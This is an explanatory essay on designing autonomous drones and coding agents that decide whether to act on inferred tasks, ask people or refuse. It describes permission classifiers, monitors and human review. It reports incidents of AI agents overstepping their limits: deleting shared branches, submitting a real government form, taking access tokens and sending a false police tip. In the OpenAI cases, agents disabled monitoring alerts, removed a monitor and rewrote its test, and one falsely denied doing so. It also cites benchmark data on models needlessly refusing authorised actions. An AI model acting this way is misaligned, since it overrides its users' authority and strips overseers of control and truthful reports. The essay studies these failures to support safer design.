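The drone's own software proposed closing the valve under the stain at tank 7, so there is no sender to check. A designer has to allow some tasks that orders leave out. For example, the drone must take off to photograph pipe rack 4, but the operator who orders the photographs doesn't mention taking off.

### What an order covers

Military planners distinguish between specified tasks, which an order names, and implied tasks, which the order does not name but a unit must perform to carry it out. For example, an order to hold the far bank of a river implies crossing the river.

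*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes "mission command", an approach used by many Western armies in which a commander states the purpose and the desired result and deliberately leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. Australian doctrine treats such initiative as a duty, but Hepworth and colleagues consider it suitable for machines only in some settings, because a machine in complicated surroundings is more likely to misread the commander's intent and overstep it.

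An inferred task is therefore not wrong in itself. An order can reasonably cover one that meets all of these conditions:

- The system can't complete the ordered task without it.
- The system can quickly restore the earlier state at little cost.
- It stays within the place, tools, time and permissions that the order provides.
- It doesn't change anything that other people own or rely on.

The table applies them to the order to photograph pipe rack 4:

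| Task the drone infers | Needed | Reversible | Within place and resources | No effect on others | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly round a scaffold beside the rack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Land on the walkway to steady the camera in wind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it blocks the way out | No |
| Fly to tank 7 for a closer picture of the stain | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Close the valve at tank 7 | No | Not fully | No | No | No |

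Closing the valve fails every test, even if the leak is real, so the decision belongs to human command. The drone can photograph the rack without touching the valve. It could reopen the valve later, but it couldn't undo a burst pipe or a spoiled batch elsewhere in the plant. The operator didn't mention tank 7 or the arm, and other people depend on the flow through that pipe.

The closer picture is harmless and probably useful, but the order doesn't cover it either. If the plant wants such pictures, it can add a standing order that lets the drone inspect anything resembling a leak from at least 5 metres away. That is safer than relaxing the tests, which would also allow tasks that nobody had considered.

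The last condition is the hardest for a machine to check. The drone may have no data showing that the walkway is an escape route, or that a crew is waiting for the contents of tank 7. If the system cannot tell whether a task meets a condition, it should therefore treat the condition as unmet. Having a separate program check the conditions also helps, because the software that proposed a task may be biased towards judging it necessary.

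### Overeager agents

Coding agents face the same problem. Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved, and in March 2026 it described a pattern that it calls "overeager" behaviour. The agent understands what the user wants and is trying to help, but does more than the user would approve. Anthropic adapted these examples from the log:

- A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on his own computer.
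- A user wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to someone else.

In the second example, the user ordered a cancellation, and the agent inferred only which job to cancel. So even a task that a user assigns can include details the system inferred. If the operator tells the drone to close "the leaking valve" and two valves are wet, the drone's choice between them needs the same scrutiny as a task it assigned itself.

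Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what its action will affect. A drone that closes a valve to be helpful is overeager, but if it closes the valve because it wrongly believes the pipe is out of use, it has made an honest mistake. In both cases the remedy is to block the action.

Under Anthropic's rule, everything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as an order. Claude Code makes exceptions for small steps. It can read and search files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project folder, where version-control software records changes for the user to review. These exceptions resemble the conditions about reversibility and place. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block each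 one.

### The two-stage classifier

The classifier works like this:

1. Claude Code gives it the user's messages and the agent's actions, including the one the agent now proposes. It leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue its way to an approval.
2. In the quick stage, the classifier gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it doesn't block the action, the action goes ahead.
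3. If it does, the reasoning stage begins. The classifier examines the same material again, this time step by step, and either confirms the block or lifts it.
4. If the block stands, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way, without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

Anthropic published these error rates:

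| Test set | Type of error | Quick stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reviews only actions that the quick stage has blocked. This reduces wrongful blocks but adds misses, because the reasoning stage can release dangerous actions and can't catch any that the quick stage let through. The benefit to users is large. An agent that takes 500 harmless actions a day that need checking would have more than 40 of them wrongly blocked with the quick stage alone, and about two with both stages.

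However, the classifier let through about nine of the 52 overeager actions, or 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 9% and 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. If the rate is 17% and the misses are independent, an agent that attempts ten overeager actions has an 84% chance of getting at least one past the classifier.

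In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated a related approval as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Approval of one action also doesn't cover a similar one later in the session. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

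A classifier on the drone could make the same mistake. If the site chief approved closing the valve at tank 5 in the morning, the classifier might treat this as consent to close the valve at tank 7 after lunch. The plant's permission policy prevents this, because an approval covers only the valve named in it and soon expires. Fixed rules like these are better for dangerous tasks that the plant can list in advance, while the classifier is more useful for tasks nobody thought to list.

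Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether code is being uploaded to a public destination. Anthropic reports that the classifier then missed 7% of synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, a British safety company, down from 12%. Those attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% miss rate for overeager actions.

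### Flagged sessions with and without the classifier

Anthropic also compared sessions in which the classifier made the decisions with sessions in which users approved each action. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and again for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for instance, scores 7 for severity.

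Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. The classifier also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, such as Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers, because the company did not randomly assign users to a mode. People may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The article doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

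The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and the safety system may have flagged sessions with and without the classifier at different rates. If it flagged more harmless sessions among those with the classifier, the 2.4% would be low even if the classifier had prevented nothing. The result supports using the classifier in place of routine clicking, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

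### Incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company hadn't intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around the obstacle instead of stopping.

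| What people ordered | What the model inferred | When a question was due |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a practice copy of a government form | That it could submit the real form instead | When the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident |
| Identify the place in a photograph | That it could take access tokens from a property map's settings file and query the server directly | When it couldn't use the map in the normal way |
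| Perform example tasks on random web pages | That sending a tip to the police was a suitable example | Before it submitted the form |

The practice form is the clearest case of an inferred task. The model had a legitimate goal but lost the means to reach it, so it chose a different one. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation. The model only needed to ask whether the real form would be acceptable, and any member of staff could have answered.

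In the police case, Claude Haiku 4.5 found a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. The instructions prohibited creating accounts and sharing personal information, among other things, but not submitting forms. A list of prohibitions will always have gaps like this. Under the rule that an agent's own choices are unauthorised, the missing prohibition would not have mattered, because nobody had asked Claude to contact the police.

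Another Haiku 4.5 case looks more like an honest mistake. The model was instructed to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. It had understood the limit, so a clearer instruction might not have helped. A web tool that could not submit forms would have prevented the error.

Anthropic thinks clearer test instructions about the target, the permitted actions and the limits on network access might have prevented some of the failures. Because people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, the company also relies on training and classifiers, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum.

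When an agent acts without asking, the people affected may not find out for months. Haiku 4.5 sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported in November.

Such behaviour is a small share of what agents do. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, states that monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. At that rate, ten million responses could still include up to 1,000 attempts.

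### Incidents at OpenAI

On 20 October OpenAI reported two cases in which agents weakened the monitoring meant to detect their own misbehaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them".

In the 3 October case, a researcher asked a GPT-6.1 Sol agent to turn employees' comments on Slack, a workplace chat service, into test tasks, and told it not to send any messages. SMARTmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that 82 messages later, while repairing part of the software, the agent decided that the ban also covered automatic alerts to the security team and had the recipient list emptied and the notifications switched off. The monitor kept recording results,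 but people no longer received its alerts.

The agent should have asked before it touched the alerts. A person who says "don't send anything" when asking for a search of chat messages almost certainly wants to avoid bothering colleagues. Much later in the conversation, the agent applied that instruction to a different kind of message with a different purpose.

In the other case, which OpenAI dates to 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent was told to copy a procedure from a reference program into a developer's code. The reference program had no monitor, so the agent removed the one in the developer's code. It also replaced a test that checked for the monitor with one that checked for its absence. When the developer asked whether it had removed the monitor, the agent said no. The agent should have asked the developer as soon as it noticed that an exact copy would remove a safeguard.

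These agents may not have been merely overeager. OpenAI has mentioned "benign" over-persistence as a possible explanation, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), but it has no satisfying explanation yet and is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring. The false denial is particularly hard to explain as excessive helpfulness. Designers can prevent the action without knowing the motive, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer now blocks attempts to switch off monitoring.

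The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that on 16 October three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, published voluntary practices for training and testing "super intelligence". The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the measures an operator has set to limit the task or ensure human oversight. By that definition, a drone that disabled the lock on its arm to reach a valve would seem to cause a control incident, but one that took an unrequested picture would not.

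### Handing an inferred task to another agent

An agent can turn its own idea into an order for another agent. Suppose the site chief tells a planning agent to close the valve at tank 7 if the tank is leaking. The planning agent sees a stain, assumes the tank is leaking, and writes "Close the valve at tank 7" to the agent that controls a drone's arm. The arm agent can't tell that the condition has not been met. Even if it treats its own ideas as unauthorised, it will close the valve, because the message looks like an order from its user.

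Narrow permissions don't solve this problem. The planning agent has a valid token for closing that valve, but the token doesn't show whether the agent's reason for ordering the closure is sound.

The check therefore belongs at the handoff, the last point at which the software has both the original request and the new task. Claude Code's check at this point can stop the task, whereas its later check on the subagent's results only adds a warning. A warning may be enough for code that nobody has used yet, but at the plant it would come after the arm had already turned the valve.

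Both of OpenAI's cases involved subagents. Entre Líneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI* reports that the Astra agent delegated its task to a subagent, although another agent had warned it not to disable the monitor "even temporarily". In the Sol case, according to SMARTmania, the subagent assigned to repair the monitoring considered switching off the alerts dangerous and advised against it, but the main agent later changed its mind.

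These cases suggest some further rules for handoffs at the plant:

- The software attaches the site chief's original request, word for word, to every task that an agent passes on.
- A separate program marks each task as "ordered" or "inferred". The agent that proposes the task cannot change the mark.
- If the original request sets a condition, such as a leak, the message includes the evidence that the condition has been met.
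- When a subagent objects to a task as dangerous, the objection goes to the operator as well as to the agent that assigned it.

For the stain, the evidence would be one photograph of a dark patch. The program at the handoff could not confirm a leak from that, so it would hold the task and send the picture to the site chief.

### Limits agreed in advance

If a system had to ask about every inferred task, its operator would spend the day answering. People can avoid many of these questions by agreeing on limits before the system sets out. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional story about an uncrewed ground vehicle that takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital:

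1. The vehicle offers three routes with different risks. The commander chooses one that is partly hidden by trees, and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed.
2. He sets limits. The vehicle must report at once if its risk of detection rises above the normal range. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the total travel time, it must notify him and recommend what to do.
3. The vehicle gives a "back-brief": it repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints so that the commander can correct any misunderstanding.
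4. On the way, the track is dustier than expected. The vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the travel time. This is within its limit, so it sends a short message and continues.
5. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message to the commander, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves when he hears of it partway through.

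The limits work well for the dust, where the vehicle can adapt without an answer. The fallen tree exposes a gap, because the commander told the vehicle to notify him but not whether to wait for his reply. Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as good use of initiative, since the casualty needed surgery and the commander's intent was clear. But under the requirement to seek human help before acting, the vehicle exceeded its authority, and the later approval doesn't change that. The commander could have closed the gap by adding, "If you can't reach me, take the shortest detour that stays under cover."

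In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a more formal version, the "advance control directive". She takes the idea from medicine, where people can record what treatment they want in case they become unable to decide. Commanders would likewise authorise a system's future actions while they still had time to think and consult experts. To prepare, they would study the system's behaviour in simulations, slowed down for fast systems such as cyber defences and sped up for slow ones such as long-range underwater drones.

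A directive for the plant could look like this:

| Situation | What the drone may do without asking | What it must ask about |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the route | Take a detour that adds up to 5% to the flight time | A longer detour |
| Pictures are blurred | Repeat up to 20 of them | Landing to steady the camera |
| Something looks like a leak | Photograph it from at least 5 metres away and alert the operator | Going closer or touching anything |
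| The drone loses contact | Continue with the photographs already ordered | Any new task, once contact returns |

On a 20-minute flight, the drone could add one minute for detours. The limit should apply to the whole flight, or the drone could add a minute at every obstacle. In its back-brief before take-off, it would list the route, the extra minute and the ban on using the arm.

### When the system understands the limits differently

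Agreed limits help only if the system and the commander understand them in the same way. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) calls a mismatch in understanding "interpretive divergence". An agent built on a language model reasons about what an ambiguous order means, and each step can change its interpretation. An enemy can also influence that interpretation with false sensor data or planted text. Authentication doesn't detect this, because the order is genuine and only the agent's understanding of it is wrong.

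A back-brief catches a misunderstanding that exists at the start, but not one that develops later. The Sol agent would probably have repeated "send no messages" correctly at the start of its task, but 82 messages later it extended the instruction to security alerts. During long tasks, the system should therefore give another back-brief whenever the kind of work changes, such as from searching messages to repairing software. Numbers also leave less room for interpretation than words. A limit of one extra minute is hard to misread, whereas "something looks like a leak" depends on the drone's judgement.

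Sahoo proposes testing for divergence before deployment. Operators write typical orders and record what they mean by them. Testers acting as attackers then manipulate the context, and assessors compare the agent's interpretation of each order with the recorded meaning. They give each pair a distance d between 0, for the same meaning, and 1, for a completely different one. The score for N orders is

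score = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

The buyer sets the minimum score, but an average can hide a disastrous error. An agent that understands 19 orders perfectly and completely misreads the twentieth scores 0.95, the same as the agents at the start of Sahoo's example mission. If the twentieth order is the one about valves, the plant should reject the agent. The buyer should therefore also set a maximum distance for any single order that could cause serious harm. Deciding how to measure the distance between two meanings is also harder than the formula suggests.

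Sahoo's other safeguard deals with small steps that add up. Each action receives an irreversibility score between 0 and 1, and the agent keeps a running total. When the total reaches a budget the commander has set, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. It must also show in advance how much of the budget its plan would use.

Sahoo's paper supports both safeguards with no more than a worked example. In the example, each drone has a budget of 5, and an action can score at most 1. A drone at the plant with the same budget could close the valve at tank 7 without having to pause, because even an action with the highest score would use only a fifth of the budget. The budget can limit the total effect of many minor actions, but the plant also needs a rule that drones must ask before working on valves.

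## Choosing whether to act, refuse or ask

A drone that must ask before it works on valves still needs a rule for its other tasks, and designers disagree about how often it should ask. Some want the system to refer every unauthorised or inferred task to a person immediately. Others want it to ask only in some cases and to decide for itself whether to act or refuse in the rest.

### The case for always asking

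A system that has misjudged its authority may also misjudge whether it needs to ask. OpenAI's Sol agent concluded that a ban on sending messages also covered security alerts, so a rule to ask when in doubt might not have stopped it. A rule to ask before doing anything that nobody ordered leaves less to the system's judgement.

Tests of language models support this argument. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task but refuse or ask about the other, because of a single change such as a conflict between two records. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of the pairs. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had seen the reason and carried on. Seven models cancelled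 a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

Designers also can't write a rule for every situation. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) argues that autonomous systems will always meet events nobody planned for, and lists asking for help as one way to prepare.

### The case for asking selectively

The people who answer a system's questions have limited time and attention. During the 2025 power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights in one day. The cars can treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the requests piled up and late answers added to congestion in some places.

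People may also stop reading the questions or switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files. In 80 of them, the problem involved users who had let the agent do everything without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of questions per session.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how asking a human reviewer more questions could reduce safety by tiring the reviewer. It uses 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which needed a person's approval or should never have run. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of questions. After that, each question lowers the reviewer's reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

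| Questions before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25 questions, a system that asked about 88% of harmless actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that asked about 26% of them was still safe at that point.

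No people took part, and the result follows from the fatigue Turan assumed. It also depends on the number of questions. If the simulated reviewer could answer 125 questions before tiring, asking about everything would be safest, because no dangerous action would get through. A drone with three questions per shift can therefore ask them all, while a plant with 50 drones and one site chief probably needs to choose which questions to ask.

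### The cost of each choice

A designer can compare the options by estimating what each costs on average. The calculation needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the order is legitimate. For an inferred task, it is the chance that a well-informed site chief would want it done.
- H is the harm from carrying out a bad order.
- D is the loss from refusing a good one.
- c is the cost of asking, including the delay.
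- a is the false approval rate, the share of bad orders that the reviewer lets through.
- r is the share of good orders that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Act | (1 − p)H |
| Refuse | pD |
| Ask | c + (1 − p)aH + prD |

A system that asks always incurs c. The reviewer may also approve a bad order, which adds (1 − p)aH on average, or refuse a good one, which adds prD on average.

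Suppose a drone receives an order at 3 a.m. to open the valve at tank 7. The order comes from the operator's station but lacks the site chief's approval, and the drone estimates a 90% chance that it is legitimate. Opening the valve on an illegitimate order would cost 500,000, refusing a legitimate one would delay a delivery and cost 2,000, and waking the site chief would cost 50. These numbers are illustrative.

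| Choice | Cost if a and r are both 1% | Cost if a and r are both 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Refuse | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Ask | 568 | 2,640 |

Acting is by far the worst choice, even though the order is probably genuine. Asking is best with a careful reviewer, but with a 5% error rate it costs more than refusing. If r stays at 1%, asking beats refusing only when

50 + 50,000a + 18 < 1,800

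which means that a must be below about 3.5%. People can do much worse. In a study by Anthropic, testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, according to a summary on the website Hyrax. If the site chief did no better with valve orders, asking would cost about 43,000.

The other numbers also give two thresholds for p. With error rates of 1%, the drone should refuse when p is below about 72%, ask when it is between 72% and 99.986%, and act only when it is higher. With error rates of 5%, it should refuse when p is below about 93%. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described this pair of thresholds for LookOut, a program that read a user's e-mail and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut did nothing when the user probably didn't want a meeting, asked when the probability was in the middle range, and filled in the calendar when it was high.

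The same calculation can favour acting when little is at stake. Suppose the operator asks for pictures of "the corroded pipe" on rack 4, and the drone finds two. It is 90% sure which one he means, and a mistake would cost 200 for a second flight. Acting therefore costs 20 on average, less than the 50 for asking. Better still, the drone could photograph both pipes. Similarly, when LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar for the whole week.

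A system can sometimes gather evidence before it chooses. Marron and colleagues give the example of a factory vehicle that nudges an unknown object to find out whether it is an empty box. The drone shouldn't touch anything near tank 7, but under its standing order it could photograph the stain twice, ten minutes apart, to see whether it is growing.

The loss from asking should also include the effect on later answers. Suppose one needless question raises the false approval rate by 0.1 percentage points when the 3 a.m. order arrives. That adds 50 to the average loss from asking about the order, as much as the direct loss from a question.

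### Why some tasks need fixed rules

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of p, and an attacker can influence the evidence behind it. If the drone rates orders sent at night as less likely to be legitimate, someone with a stolen key can send one at 10 a.m. and mention a real maintenance job. If this raises the drone's estimate that the order is legitimate to 99.99%, acting appears to have an expected loss of 50, compared with about 70 for asking, so the drone would open the valve even though the order is not legitimate.

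Some harms also should not be given a finite value. If H stands for a worker's death, any finite value of H implies that at some value of p, the drone should risk his life to avoid asking a question. The worker has not agreed to take that risk.

The plant therefore needs fixed rules for dangerous or irreversible tasks, and can use the calculation for the rest. The controller would apply the first row that fits:

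| Situation | What the drone does |
|---|---|
| The order fails authentication, or the plant has banned the task | Refuses and reports it |
| The task is hard to undo or could hurt someone, and has no current approval | Never acts without approval |
| The order covers the task | Acts |
| Anything else | Compares the three costs |

In the second row, the calculation can still help the system choose between asking and refusing, for example when the only available reviewer has already answered 60 questions that night. The last row departs from the strict requirement to ask about every inferred task. A plant that must meet that requirement can approve harmless choices in advance, such as photographing both pipes when an order is ambiguous.

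*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar sequence for software agents. Rules that forbid actions apply first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do.

Designers can also make a system ask less often by limiting what it can damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission prompts when Claude Code ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can work without asking. A drone with a locked arm would also have fewer reasons to ask, but someone has to set the limits correctly.

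### Conformal prediction

A system that asks only when it is uncertain needs a way to measure its uncertainty. A language model can attach a confidence score to each possible action, but a score of 90% doesn't mean the model is right nine times out of ten. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, corrects for this using examples with known answers.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots whose plans came from a language model. Their system, KnowNo, works like this:

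1. The designers collect typical scenarios, 400 in the experiments, and mark the right action in each.
2. For every scenario, the model proposes four actions and scores them, together with a fifth option for anything not listed.
3. The designers choose a success rate, such as 85%, and set a cut-off that the right action clears in at least that share of the examples. For 400 examples, that means 341. In practice they set it slightly lower, in case the examples happen to be unusually easy.
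4. At work, the robot discards every option below the cut-off. If exactly one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the operator tells the drone to photograph "the valve by tank 7". If two valves score 0.55 and 0.35, the drone asks which one he means. If they score 0.90 and 0.06, it photographs the first.

The method guarantees that the robot will complete at least 85% of new tasks correctly, provided that the tasks resemble the examples, the person answers correctly and the robot can carry out the chosen action. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, because the robot then asks for help more often. In tests on a kitchen robot's tasks, the system needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and in 86% with OpenAI's weaker-performing GPT-3.5.

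KnowNo needed 10–24% less help than the methods the researchers compared it with. It still asked for help at least once in 92% of trials when a robot arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%. Without help, its plans were right in only 41% of trials.

The guarantee has serious gaps for the valve at tank 7. It is an average over all tasks, so the permitted 15% of failures could include every valve order. It also depends on orders resembling the examples, and an attacker's orders don't. Finally, the method identifies which action the speaker meant but doesn't check whether he had the authority to order it.

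High targets also require many examples. To limit failures to one in 10,000, the plant would need at least 9,999 labelled scenarios. With fewer, the method can't exclude any option, so the drone would always ask. A plant might not see that many valve orders in decades.

Newer methods use other signals. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the model scores how much the request leaves open, separately from its confidence in the action. A score of 0.5 means the model would be guessing at a preference the user probably has but hasn't stated. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a small model keeps updating its estimate of its success and hands the task to a stronger model when doing so has a better expected result. The method fails in simulations when the estimates are badly calibrated.

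### Whether language-model agents ask when they should

Models can learn fairly easily to weigh the penalty for a wrong answer against the penalty for asking, but they are poor at estimating their own accuracy. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then choose between acting on the prediction and asking a person. The researchers assumed that the person's answer is always right. A system should then ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 1 − c/H, where c is the penalty for asking and H is the penalty for a wrong answer. If H is four times c, the threshold is 75%.

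The researchers told the models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and looked for the accuracy at which each model asked half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, which belong to the same family. Two other models would have asked more than half the time even at 100% accuracy. A buyer has to measure the threshold because it can't be inferred from a model's size or maker.

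Before training, one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, made the right choice in 62% of cases at the 75% threshold. After training on worked examples of the calculation, it was right almost every time, even on a type of decision it had not seen in training. But when the researchers did not tell it how accurate its predictions were, it made up figures and its score fell to about 84%. Without that information, the eight models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the tested combinations of model and condition. The drone would have the same problem with the 3 a.m. order, because nobody can tell it what p is.

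Other tests give conflicting results on whether models ask too rarely or too often. In AgentAbstain, models usually asked too rarely. They completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed, but refused or asked in only 59% of the cases where they should have stopped. Serdar and Mertayak (2026) found the opposite in *SteerBench-Work*. They showed models a proposed action with all the relevant evidence and asked whether it should go ahead. The models wrongly held back 28.1% of authorised actions and wrongly allowed only 1.0% of unsafe ones.

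In one scenario, an agent tried to send a single debt notice, and signed records confirmed that it was lawful. The case resembled a known scandal over unlawful notices, and 24 of the 30 model configurations blocked the notice. At an error rate of 28.1%, a plant would get about 28 needless questions for every 100 authorised actions. Real orders are probably easier to judge than these scenarios, which the researchers built around well-known failures.

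The difference may arise because in SteerBench-Work the models judged an action that someone else had proposed, whereas in AgentAbstain they did the work themselves. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models both ways on the same 48 scenarios, and every one asked less often when doing the work. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but asked the user a question in only 4.2% of its attempts at the tasks. The cause is unclear because the two tests differed in several ways. For example, the models saw a specific proposed action only when judging.

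The plant therefore shouldn't rely on a test in which a model only describes what it would do. It could also have a separate program stop each proposed action and submit it for judgement, as Claude Code does with its classifier. This would probably catch more of the actions that need a question, but it would also lead to more unnecessary questions.

Agents also can't ask all their questions at the start. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred three to five pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, and let agents ask a simulated colleague for them. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 91% of the time with full information, but only 39% when it had to work out what to ask. It found 61% of the gaps while working, but only 11% when it could read just the task description. A back-brief before take-off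 would likewise miss many of the drone's questions.

An agent failed if it left a single gap unresolved. The researchers also counted irrelevant questions, so an agent couldn't do well by asking about everything. They trained a smaller model on this combined score, and it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including in the field it had not trained on.

All these tests used older models than companies now sell, so the exact rates have probably changed. The effect of clear rules seems more likely to last. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, the models chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97% of the time.

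Rewording one sentence in a model's instructions can reduce needless requests for approval. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) tested two small models whose instructions said that some actions needed approval, without saying which. Changing this to say that approval was necessary only where the rules or the user's request called for it reduced needless requests from 278 to 112 in 1,920 runs, while the number of necessary requests hardly changed. The number of unauthorised actions didn't fall significantly, however, so the controller would still have to block valve work that lacks approval.

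## What the system does while it waits

A machine in motion can't simply pause until someone answers its question. A hovering drone drains its battery. A car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes about half as hard as it can needs seven seconds and almost 100 metres to stop, and may then be standing in traffic. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the system does while it waits, and what it does if nobody answers.

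### Four ways to wait

In each case the system leaves the disputed task undone. It can then do one of four things:

- **Continue:** It carries on with the last task that somebody authorised.
- **Hold:** It stays where it is, ready to resume.
- **Retreat:** It moves to a place that its designers or operator chose beforehand.
- **Shut down:** It switches off its motors or ends its program.

The drone can usually continue its current task, because a question about the valve at tank 7 is no reason to stop photographing pipe rack 4. Continuing is the wrong choice if the question also casts doubt on the current task. For example, if the drone has reason to think someone has stolen the operator's key, the order for the photographs may also be false.

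Holding position suits a short wait and retreating suits a longer one, though retreating takes the drone away from whatever it was watching. Shutting down is the hardest of the three to reverse. The Department of Defense notes that a system may need a record of its last state and configuration to recover from an unintended shutdown.

### Safe states in different settings

Whether a state's risk is acceptable depends on the system's mode and surroundings, so no state is safe everywhere. The Department of Defense gives the example of an armed weapon, which is safe when the system is engaging a target but unsafe during transport. At the plant, the drone can safely lock its arm in flight, but locking it while it grips a valve leaves the drone attached to the pipe. Hovering beside tank 7 is harmless if the stain is rainwater, but if it is a leak of flammable liquid, the drone's motors could ignite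 the vapour.

| System | Usual safe state | When that state is unsafe | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Hovering clear of people and equipment | The battery is low or there may be flammable vapour | Fly to a planned landing place |
| Car | Stopped with the parking brake on | It is on a railway crossing or blocking a fire engine | Clear the area, then stop |
| Ship | Moving slowly with room to manoeuvre | Wind or current is pushing it towards rocks | Use the engines to hold position or reach open water |
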